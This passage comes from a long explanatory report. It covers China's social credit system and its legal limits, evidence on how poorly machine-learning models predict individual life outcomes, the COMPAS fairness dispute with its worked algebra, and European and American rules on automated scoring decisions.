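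The separation is incomplete. Sesame Credit includes the court's list of defaulters, and its owner signed an agreement with Rongcheng under which residents with high Sesame scores could borrow library books without a deposit. The same court judgment could therefore affect a user in several places, even though there is no single score.

The 2014 plan also added to the confusion by setting 2020 as the target date for records covering all of society. Foreign reports often treated that year as the start of one unified system. Some early experiments did closely resemble the popular picture. In 2010 Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began giving points for looking after elderly relatives and deducting them for illegally petitioning higher authorities. High scorers got faster promotions and access to top schools, while low scorers had trouble getting some permits and social services. The county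 dropped the scheme after residents and state media objected, including one state newspaper that compared it to the "good citizen" certificates Japan issued during its wartime occupation.

Correcting the belief does not remove the worry behind it. The police run other surveillance systems that MERICS considers far more invasive, and a person can lose a great deal by being blacklisted, even without a score.

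### New limits and a missing law

The central government has restricted the system since 2019. It banned punishments for low scores and minor offences and narrowed the definition of severe untrustworthiness. A listing for severe untrustworthiness now requires both a serious violation of the law and either a major threat to health and safety, disruption of the market or a failure to meet national defence obligations. The law on administrative penalties, revised in January 2021, also indicates that humans should review machine-collected evidence.

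The 2025 guidelines go further. Local governments may evaluate individuals only to guide rewards, and may not use private information or anything unrelated to credit. A penalty that reduces people's rights or adds to their duties must be based on a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation. People can also "repair" their credit by putting things right, after which agencies must promptly stop publishing the offence, take them off the list and lift the penalties. Later that year, the State Council issued a separate plan to improve credit repair. Repair is fair to people like Liu Hu, and the government's own reasoning about incentives requires it, because if the fake-oil seller could never regain his good name, he would have no future business to protect and little incentive to stop cheating.

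These are improvements, but they leave large gaps. Because local regulations count as a legal basis, provinces and many cities can authorise penalties themselves. Rewarding high scorers can also amount to punishing low ones. If nine out of ten residents of a city get cheaper loans, the tenth is in effect penalised. The same guidelines also add new blacklists for property, the internet and recruitment, and make it the default for agencies to share records.

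A legal basis also justifies the system only to the extent that the law is just. MERICS points out that the system enforces censorship rules as well as rules on food safety. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had switched to teaching in Mandarin.

A national social credit law is supposed to settle what agencies may record and punish. The government circulated a first draft internally in December 2020 and published one for comment in November 2022. The guidelines of March 2025 still called for the law to pass. It was not among the bills Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) named when the legislature's standing committee met in August 2026, so it was probably still a draft that December. Until it passes, the system rests on thousands of separate documents, and people in different cities can face different consequences for the same act.

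### Adding AI

In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a study of what would change if Chinese agencies combined their ratings with AI. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), a news agency report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, summarises the study. Lin expects benefits, since agencies could assess risks better, work more efficiently and find people who need help. He cites a platform in Anhui province that combines data from different sources to identify people on low incomes and improve welfare delivery.

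Lin also warns that ratings based on people's online and offline activities could be opaque and discriminatory, and that poor data or a badly designed model would produce unfair results. He thinks that without strict rules on data and strong oversight, a tool for managing risk could become a way to monitor people's behavior. He wants transparent procedures, reliable algorithms and clear limits on administrative power.

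He observes that a rating may affect how a hospital, a bank or a benefits office treats people even if it does not appear to change their legal rights. This exposes a weakness in the 2025 guidelines, which require the strictest legal basis only for measures that reduce rights or add duties. An agency that used a rating to choose whom to inspect first, or whom to tell about a subsidy, could argue that it had done neither.

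AI would also change the system because a predictive model can mark people as risks when they have done nothing wrong, whereas a blacklist entry requires a past offence. The old system's inefficiency has accidentally protected people, because agencies failed to share most of their records and much of what they collected was useless. Language models that can read untidy documents could remove some of that protection even if the rules stayed the same.

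### What people in China think

Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, ran the best-known survey of Chinese opinion on social credit systems in early 2018 and reported it in *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019). Of 2,209 Chinese internet users, 80 percent approved of them, 19 percent were neutral and 1 percent disapproved. Approval was highest among older, richer, better-educated and urban people. Kostka found that these groups saw the systems mainly as a source of benefits and a way to promote honest dealing, and less as a threat to privacy.

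Fear of criticising an authoritarian government may have inflated the survey's approval figure, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The question covered commercial products such as Sesame Credit as well as government schemes. Most respondents used a commercial product, and few knew they were part of a government scheme, so many were approving of a service that had let them rent a bicycle without a deposit. Even in Rongcheng, Mistreanu found that many residents did not know about their score until they needed it for a mortgage or a job application.

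People can also approve of the idea and fear how officials apply it. In a poll by the newspaper *China Youth Daily*, cited by MERICS, 83.9 percent of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it.

In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao surveyed 750 college students in three regions and told some of them, chosen at random, how the social credit system could be used for repression. This significantly reduced support. Telling students that the system helps maintain social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had heard it many times before. In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about social credit from state media were more supportive. State media may have increased their support, or people who already liked the government may have preferred its media. The experiment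 avoids this ambiguity because students were chosen at random to receive the information.

Students are not typical citizens, and an answer given minutes after reading a text may not last. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that the system is acceptable because the people it covers accept it. Their consent counts for less when the government controls what they hear about the system. But the experiment doesn't show that informed citizens would reject social credit altogether. Unpaid court judgments and unsafe food are real problems, and people could reasonably support a list of wealthy defaulters while opposing a penalty for petitioning.

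### Whether behaviour has improved

In Rongcheng, Mistreanu was surprised to see cars stop for pedestrians at crossings, which she had not seen in any other Chinese city. A local entrepreneur told her that people's behaviour had improved over the past six months because drivers were afraid of losing points. But the city had set up its scheme more than four years earlier, in late 2013, so the recent improvement may have had another cause, such as stricter enforcement of traffic rules. The people she interviewed had also chosen to speak to a foreign reporter in a place where, she noted, nobody wanted to discuss difficult times. Separating the effect of the points from that of ordinary fines would require comparing Rongcheng with a similar city that had the same policing but no scores.

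The figures on blacklists are also hard to interpret. Cao reports that the number of people added to the court's list has kept falling. More debtors may now be paying, or judges may be listing fewer of those who don't, since the central government has told courts to be stricter about whom they list. The share of companies on blacklists fell by 0.21 percentage points to 1.1 percent between 2018 and 2019, and MERICS thinks new guidance on listing may have been the reason. A count of punishments cannot show whether conduct improved if the rules for punishing people changed at the same time. A better measure would compare the share of court-ordered debts paid within a year by listed debtors and by similar unlisted ones.

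The list of defaulters probably makes some people pay their debts, because it takes away things they want and gives them a way to get those things back. Showing that social credit has made people more trustworthy would require evidence that they also behave well when nobody is scoring them. A driver who stops at a crossing to save five points is complying with a rule, which doesn't show that the driver would stop without the points.

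Points could even weaken that motive. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when some day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. They continued to do so after the fines ended. A Meritown resident who knows that volunteering can cancel an offence may come to see offences the same way. The Rongcheng entrepreneur described the opposite effect, saying that drivers worried about their points at first and then got used to stopping. Rongcheng could test which effect is stronger by ending point deductions for traffic offences, keeping the fines, and counting how many drivers still stop.

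## How well scores predict what one person will do

The case for scores over human discretion depends on accuracy, but a score can accurately predict how many borrowers in a group will default without showing which ones. A bank can accept this because it profits from the group as a whole. A borrower gets a single decision on her own loan, so it matters to her how well the score separates people who will default from people who won't.

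### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of this kind. The test used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed parents, children and teachers and visited many homes between each child's birth and age nine, then went back when the child was 15. Before releasing the age-15 data, the organisers invited other researchers to predict part of it.

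The entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, along with the outcomes when the child was 15 for half of them. They had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades and grit, whether the family faced eviction or material hardship, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

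The organisers scored the entries by R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors ÷ squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is about 11 percent smaller than when predicting the average, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. At 0.05, it is about 2.5 percent smaller.

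A model with four variables came close to the winners and beat many of the entries that could draw on thousands. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself (or something similar) at age nine. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Nearly all the teams made large errors about the same families, such as those who lost their homes and those whose children had unusually high or low grades. Some of these are the families a social worker would most want to find in advance.

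For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to learn why the predictions failed. An earlier version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), distinguishes learning error from irreducible error. Learning error occurs when the data contain a useful pattern but too few examples for an algorithm to find it. Irreducible error comes from things the data leave out, such as an event after the last interview. Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error.

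### Larger registers and newer models

A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, so learning error might explain much of the failure. A Dutch challenge tested this with far more people. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They began with a detailed survey of 1,382 people. Some teams then used government registers covering about six million people, with records going back to 1995.

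The challenge scored models by F1, which combines the share of new parents a model identifies with the share of its predicted births that happen. A perfect model scores 1.

| What the model used | Data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | Registers | 0.19 |
| A language model trained further on life histories | Registers | 0.57 |
| A transformer trained on sequences of life events | Registers | 0.57 |
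| An ensemble of decision trees | Registers | 0.59 |
| People's stated plans to have children | Survey | 0.64 |
| An ensemble of decision trees | Survey | 0.76 |

The best register model identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, but 45 percent of the births it predicted did not happen. Part of the survey's advantage comes from the larger share of new parents in its sample, which raises F1. But the register model still made larger errors when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model of each kind on the same people, even though it was trained on thousands of times as many people. The registers did not record what people wanted, and the survey models got much worse without that information.

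Chance also limits any forecast of births, because couples who are alike in every way may conceive at different times or not at all. The researchers simulated conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that chance would limit a register model to an F1 of 0.88 to 0.96. The best model was far below that, so there is room for improvement, but more records of the same kind would probably add little because the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people.

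The transformer and the language model were the most modern entries. A transformer is the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it can process moves, jobs and marriages in order, much as it processes the words of a sentence. Such models have done better in other studies. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turned the records of 6.9 million people into short written biographies and predicted who would later move, which transformers did better than simpler baselines. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to survey data, so that its general training could make up for the small number of people in most surveys. These methods may well raise accuracy, but a model can beat a baseline and still be wrong about many individuals.

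In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (October 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues returned to the data on the American families. The six outcomes in the original challenge might have been unusually hard to predict, so they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

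Some things were much easier to predict, including the child's height (0.62), whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63) and household income (0.53). These mostly change slowly, so a good forecast for age 15 largely repeats what was true at age nine. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with a formula that used a single variable, and the chosen models' median gain in R² was 0.01. For height the gain was about 0.3, but a formula with two variables, the child's sex and height at age nine relative to other children, did nearly as well as the complex model.

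The researchers' results apply most directly to forecasts made six years ahead, using standard machine-learning methods and data on a few thousand people. Many public agencies predict only weeks or months ahead and have more cases to learn from, which should make their predictions more accurate. But agencies must apply their models to future cases, when conditions may have changed, while the researchers trained and tested theirs on children of the same age in the same years.

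### The COMPAS dispute

American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It gives each person a risk score from 1 to 10, and by 2018 courts had used it on more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table shows the results for the two largest groups.

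| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score suggesting that they would. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores predicted equally well for both groups, which is roughly what the last row shows. Both sides were right about the numbers but disagreed about which ones measure fairness. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found an error in how ProPublica had built its dataset. The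 error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent but had little effect on the rates in the middle rows.

COMPAS was also not very accurate for either group, since about 65 percent of its predictions were right. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed short descriptions of real defendants from the same county to 400 people online who had no particular expertise in criminal justice. These people's predictions were right 62 percent of the time on average. A formula based on age and number of previous convictions was right 67 percent of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

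Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict risk, when most of these record an offender's needs and do not affect the risk score. It also criticised them for not testing their results on a separate sample. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company added that equal accuracy confirmed that COMPAS worked. The correction about the inputs seems fair, but it doesn't explain why a court should buy software that predicts no better than two facts already in the defendant's file.

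A more serious weakness of the comparison with lay people is that the participants had an easy task. They saw five relevant facts about each defendant and learned after every guess whether they were right, while judges have to pick out the relevant facts from long reports and often never learn what happened. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But when they asked about violent crime and gave no feedback, people were right 60 percent of the time and COMPAS 89 percent.

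The 89 percent figure makes the software look more accurate than it is. Only 11 percent of these defendants had a new arrest for violence, so predicting no violence for everyone would also have been right 89 percent of the time. A better test is to rank everyone by risk and measure what share of reoffenders fall in the riskier half. When people ranked another group of offenders, with fuller descriptions and no feedback, the riskier half contained 58 percent of those who returned to prison, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A widely used risk checklist reached 74 percent, and the researchers' own formula reached 80 percent. The participants were not judges, who might do better, but the result suggests that formulas have an advantage when the relevant information is spread over many facts.

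### When the outcome is rare

ProPublica also found that only about one in five people whom COMPAS flagged as likely to reoffend violently were later arrested for a violent crime. Even a good test can have a figure this low when few people engage in the behavior it is meant to predict.

Suppose a benefits office checks 100,000 claimants, of whom 1 percent are committing fraud. Its test catches 80 percent of the fraudsters and clears 95 percent of the honest claimants.

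| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 people flagged, 800, or about 14 percent, are fraudsters. If 10 percent of claimants were cheating, 64 percent of the people flagged by the same test would be fraudsters. With fraud at 1 percent, the test would have to clear about 99.2 percent of honest claimants, instead of 95 percent, for half of its flags to be right. Overall accuracy is misleading here because the test classifies almost 95 percent of claimants correctly, but an office that flagged nobody would be right about 99 percent of them.

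The test may still be worth using. Inspectors would find 800 fraudsters by visiting the 5,750 flagged claimants, compared with about 58 by visiting the same number of claimants chosen at random. An honest claimant loses an hour to the visit. But if the office used the same predictions to stop payments to everyone flagged, 4,950 honest people would lose their income.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

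Simple algebra shows that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute could not both have had the kind of fairness they wanted, given that the groups were rearrested at different rates.

Take a group of N people in which a share p will reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the test misses, so it correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

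FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 93 |
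| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the test misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, with COMPAS as her example. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. If a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, the average score of people who will reoffend and the average score of people who won't cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

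Different base rates account for much of the gap that ProPublica found. If white defendants had the base rate of black defendants in its data but kept the same PPV and FNR, the formula implies that their false positive rate would rise from 23 to 38 percent. That is about two-thirds of the way to the 45 percent rate for black defendants. The exact share is uncertain because of the error in the dataset.

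A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for black defendants. It would then sometimes detain a white defendant and release a black defendant with the same estimated risk. Many people would consider this unfair too, and the algebra doesn't show which unfairness is worse. It also isn't an argument for human discretion, because the formula applies to any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's.

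Better prediction would reduce the conflict. If the PPV in the example rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the false positive rates would fall to about 8 and 2 percent, and the gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to 6. The conflict is therefore most serious for outcomes that are hard to predict. The base rates may also be misleading, because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will rearrest more of its offenders, and a score can predict those arrests correctly while exaggerating how much more crime people there commit.

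### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these problems into a general case against "predictive optimization", which it defines as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about the person based on that prediction. From 47 examples, the paper selects eight important ones, including COMPAS, a child-protection tool in Pennsylvania and the online lender Upstart. It identifies seven flaws and finds at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems.

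Weak prediction and unequal errors are two of the seven, but several of the others would remain even if predictions were accurate. A university might correctly predict that a student will drop out and offer her tutoring, but tutoring won't help if she is leaving to move to another city. An algorithm may also predict the wrong thing. One American health program aimed to find the patients with the greatest medical needs but predicted their costs, which can be low for very ill people who have poor access to care. And a decision can change the outcome, as when a higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default.

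A tool can also fail in a new place. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for pretrial decisions based on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Independent testing can also show that a tool is less accurate than its maker claimed. The health technology company Epic advertised that its program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would rank a patient who developed it above one who did not 76 to 83 percent of the time. A later study found that the rate was 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

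Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid the flaws. They illustrate this with a fictional American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Teenagers from wealthy neighbourhoods score better, families cannot plan for when a child will qualify, and those who fail cannot find out why. An age limit predicts accidents less accurately, but anyone can look it up, and everyone eventually reaches it.

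A weak predictor may still be better than whatever an organisation would use instead, because people predict poorly too. Formulas have matched or beaten experts in most comparisons since the 1950s, and in the New York bail study a model chose whom to release better than judges did. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, but point out that simple formulas people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, similarly found that complex models did only slightly better than simpler ones, and kept the simpler ones because people could interpret them.

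This answer defeats the argument for complex or secret models, but not the argument for scoring. A points table also predicts what individuals will do, and it can also be designed to predict the wrong outcome or use thresholds taken from the wrong place. Putting the whole burden of proof on developers is also hard to justify, because existing practice has often never had to meet one. A court that rejects a score for lack of evidence goes back to relying on judges whose accuracy may never have been measured. It would be fairer to test the score and existing practice on the same cases, and to demand stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

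### Uses that the evidence supports

Ordinary credit scoring is among the better-supported uses. Default is fairly common, and lenders record it directly, usually within a year or two. The scores separate borrowers well. On Experian's chart, about 40 percent of accounts in the lowest band went bad, compared with about 7 percent of those with scores between 648 and 662. But most people in the lowest band still paid, so the chart is better evidence for charging them more or lending them less than for treating a low score as proof of unreliability, as a landlord or employer might.

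Good evidence also supports using scores to decide whom to inspect first or whom to offer help, provided that the help works and a mistake does the person little harm. The evidence for using them in bail decisions is more mixed. They can help a judge release more people without increasing the number who fail to appear, but a flag for future violence is a poor reason to detain someone if four out of five people flagged are not later arrested for violence.

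Long-range forecasts of a child's life have the weakest support. An agency that labelled children at age 9 by their expected hardship at age 15 would be wrong about many of them, and would gain little from a complex model. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check first whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the purpose, and then whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert by enough to justify its cost.

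Sometimes an organisation could ask people what they plan to do. The Dutch survey predicted births well largely because it included people's own plans, which the registers lacked. Asking works less well when people have a reason to lie, as a loan applicant does if she expects to default, and she will rarely admit it. But a university that wants to know which students may leave, and why, could learn a lot by asking them.

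## Whether a human decision and an explanation are enough

People who cannot respond to a score have reason to complain even when the score is accurate. Since the 1970s, European lawmakers have let organisations score people but have tried to address this complaint by promising those people a human decision, an explanation and a chance to reply.

### From a French scandal to Article 22

The rule on automated decisions grew out of a scandal in France. A news report revealed that the government wanted to use a database called SAFARI to link everything it held on each citizen through a single identifier, and parliament eventually responded with the data protection law of 1978. According to Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, the government's bill prohibited fully automated decisions only in courts and public offices, but parliament extended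 the prohibition to private organisations. Courts could not use automated systems even as an aid. The legislators accepted that human judges make mistakes, but they were more worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They pointed to "crime coefficients" in the United States, although the danger in France was still mostly in the future.

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a similar rule for all member states. It feared that powerful institutions would judge people solely by their "data shadow", the image of them in the files, and that people would lose influence over decisions about themselves. Bygrave dates this passage to the 1990 proposal, while Djeffal connects it with the Commission's second draft. The Commission also feared that officials would trust a computer's result too much because it looked objective. That is a problem for a rule that relies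 on human decisions, because an official who trusts the computer too much adds little by approving its result.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work, if those decisions had legal or other significant effects on them. It allowed exceptions for some contracts and for decisions authorised by law, provided that safeguards protected the person. The Commission had originally wanted no exceptions. The European Parliament added them, along with a right to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavourable result.

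Bygrave doubted that Article 15 would achieve much. Countries could leave it to each person to object, and an organisation that received a valid objection had to look critically at its criteria but didn't have to change them. But he read "significant effects" broadly, arguing that in some circumstances the insult to a person's dignity from being judged by a machine might be enough by itself.

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 applies to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if one of three exceptions applies:

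- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests
- the person has explicitly consented

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Consent is the weakest of the three exceptions, because an applicant who needs a loan will usually give it. Djeffal notes that the Commission rejected consent as an exception when it was drafting the 1995 directive.

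The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members, addresses the complaint about having no say more directly. Its data protection convention, as revised in 2018, gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A bank could satisfy that wording by listening to an applicant, whether a person or a machine made the original decision.

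### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete entries she considered wrong. It told her the score and outlined its method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a third party "draws strongly" on to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

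The judges wanted to close a gap that would have existed if only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision. The woman could then have demanded an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked. The bureau knew, but would have owed her much less. The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This reading removed one of Bygrave's doubts about the older rule.

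The judgment makes it harder for two companies to avoid responsibility by blaming each other, but it sets no threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 percent of people with low scores clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 60 percent after checking their income and savings is harder to classify. A bureau may also not know how its customers use its scores, although it can ask them.

### What a scored person can find out

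In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet invoked its trade secrets and would not fully explain the result. The dispute reached the Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

In February 2025 the judges ruled that a person in this position is entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A company might meet this duty by telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough.

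A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled that a country may not have a general rule denying access to trade secrets, as Austria did.

An explanation of this kind could show the refused applicant in Siddiqi's textbook that her address made the difference between approval and refusal. She scored 11 points below neutral for recent credit inquiries, 9 below for her postal code and 6 below for her use of available credit. Suppose that her total was 540 and that the lender required 560. Neutral points for all three would raise her total to 566 and reverse the refusal. If she reached neutral only on the two that concern her own use of credit, her total would be 557, still three points short.

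She would not learn why her address should count. Górski argues that technical explanations like this often fail consumers for that reason. He distinguishes how a system reaches a result from what would justify it, and thinks a lender should have to give a legal justification as well. A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but the parties receive reasons they can test against the law. The bank would likewise have to defend its use of postal codes, not just disclose it. Courts might find that too demanding, since the Court of Justice asked for an explanation of the procedure and did not mention a defence of each factor. But the applicant cannot contest the decision properly without knowing how the bank would defend it.

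Borrowers in the EU now have a stronger right under Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026. They can ask for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, express their own view and have the assessment and the decision reviewed. The right applies when the assessment involves automated processing, even if a bank employee makes the final decision, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Górski considers this article more important for credit than the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

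Regulators have begun to enforce the duty to explain. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, and the company had not given them adequate reasons when they asked. The much larger Dutch fine against Uber in 2026 was also partly for failing to give its drivers information.

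### The plan to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed replacing the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

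An online lender could almost always employ people to read applications, so on a strict reading its software would rarely count as necessary. Under the Commission's version, the lender could routinely automate refusals, and applicants would have to ask for a human afterwards, which many probably wouldn't do.

Governments resisted these changes. The first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A May 2026 draft kept a rewritten article but restored the words "right not to be subject", according to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). It moved the point about necessity into a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide judges but isn't binding in the way an article is. Under this draft, the European Data Protection Board,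 which brings together national regulators, would write guidelines on the criteria for Article 22. Barczentewicz, who supports the Commission's reform, complained that this gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' joint position. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. For its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy proposed by members of the Parliament. The original Article 22 therefore still applied in December 2026.

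The package could also make scores harder to investigate. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, Turki (2026) recalls that Uber drivers used their right of access to personal data to defend their rights at work. The study concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken data protection for all workers in the EU. One of the Commission's ideas was to let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might try to refuse a driver's request for evidence for an unfair dismissal claim on this ground, although the driver would be using the data for much the same reason as the woman who challenged SCHUFA.

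### The American route

American law gives a refused borrower no general right to a human decision. Its main protections are the right to correct errors in the credit file and the right to know why the lender refused. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, people can see their credit file and dispute errors, which the credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so, name the bureau and disclose the score it used, with the main factors that lowered it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its regulations, the lender must also give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough.

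The right to correct a file is useful because errors are common. In a study for Congress published in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three main credit bureaus. About one in five got a bureau to correct an error on at least one report, and about one in 20 saw a score change by more than 25 points. Somebody only had to establish facts, such as that a debt belonged to another person with the same name, without judging anyone's character or prospects.

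But someone whose file is accurate has little left to dispute. She can learn that recent inquiries lowered her score, but neither law lets her demand that anyone reconsider how much inquiries should lower it.

Job applicants have had less protection in practice, and two lawsuits show different ways to get more. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

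Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA had argued that banks make the lending decisions. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. She has not ruled that the software discriminates. Fast rejections in the middle of the night don't prove it on their own, because a simple filter for a required licence would produce them too.

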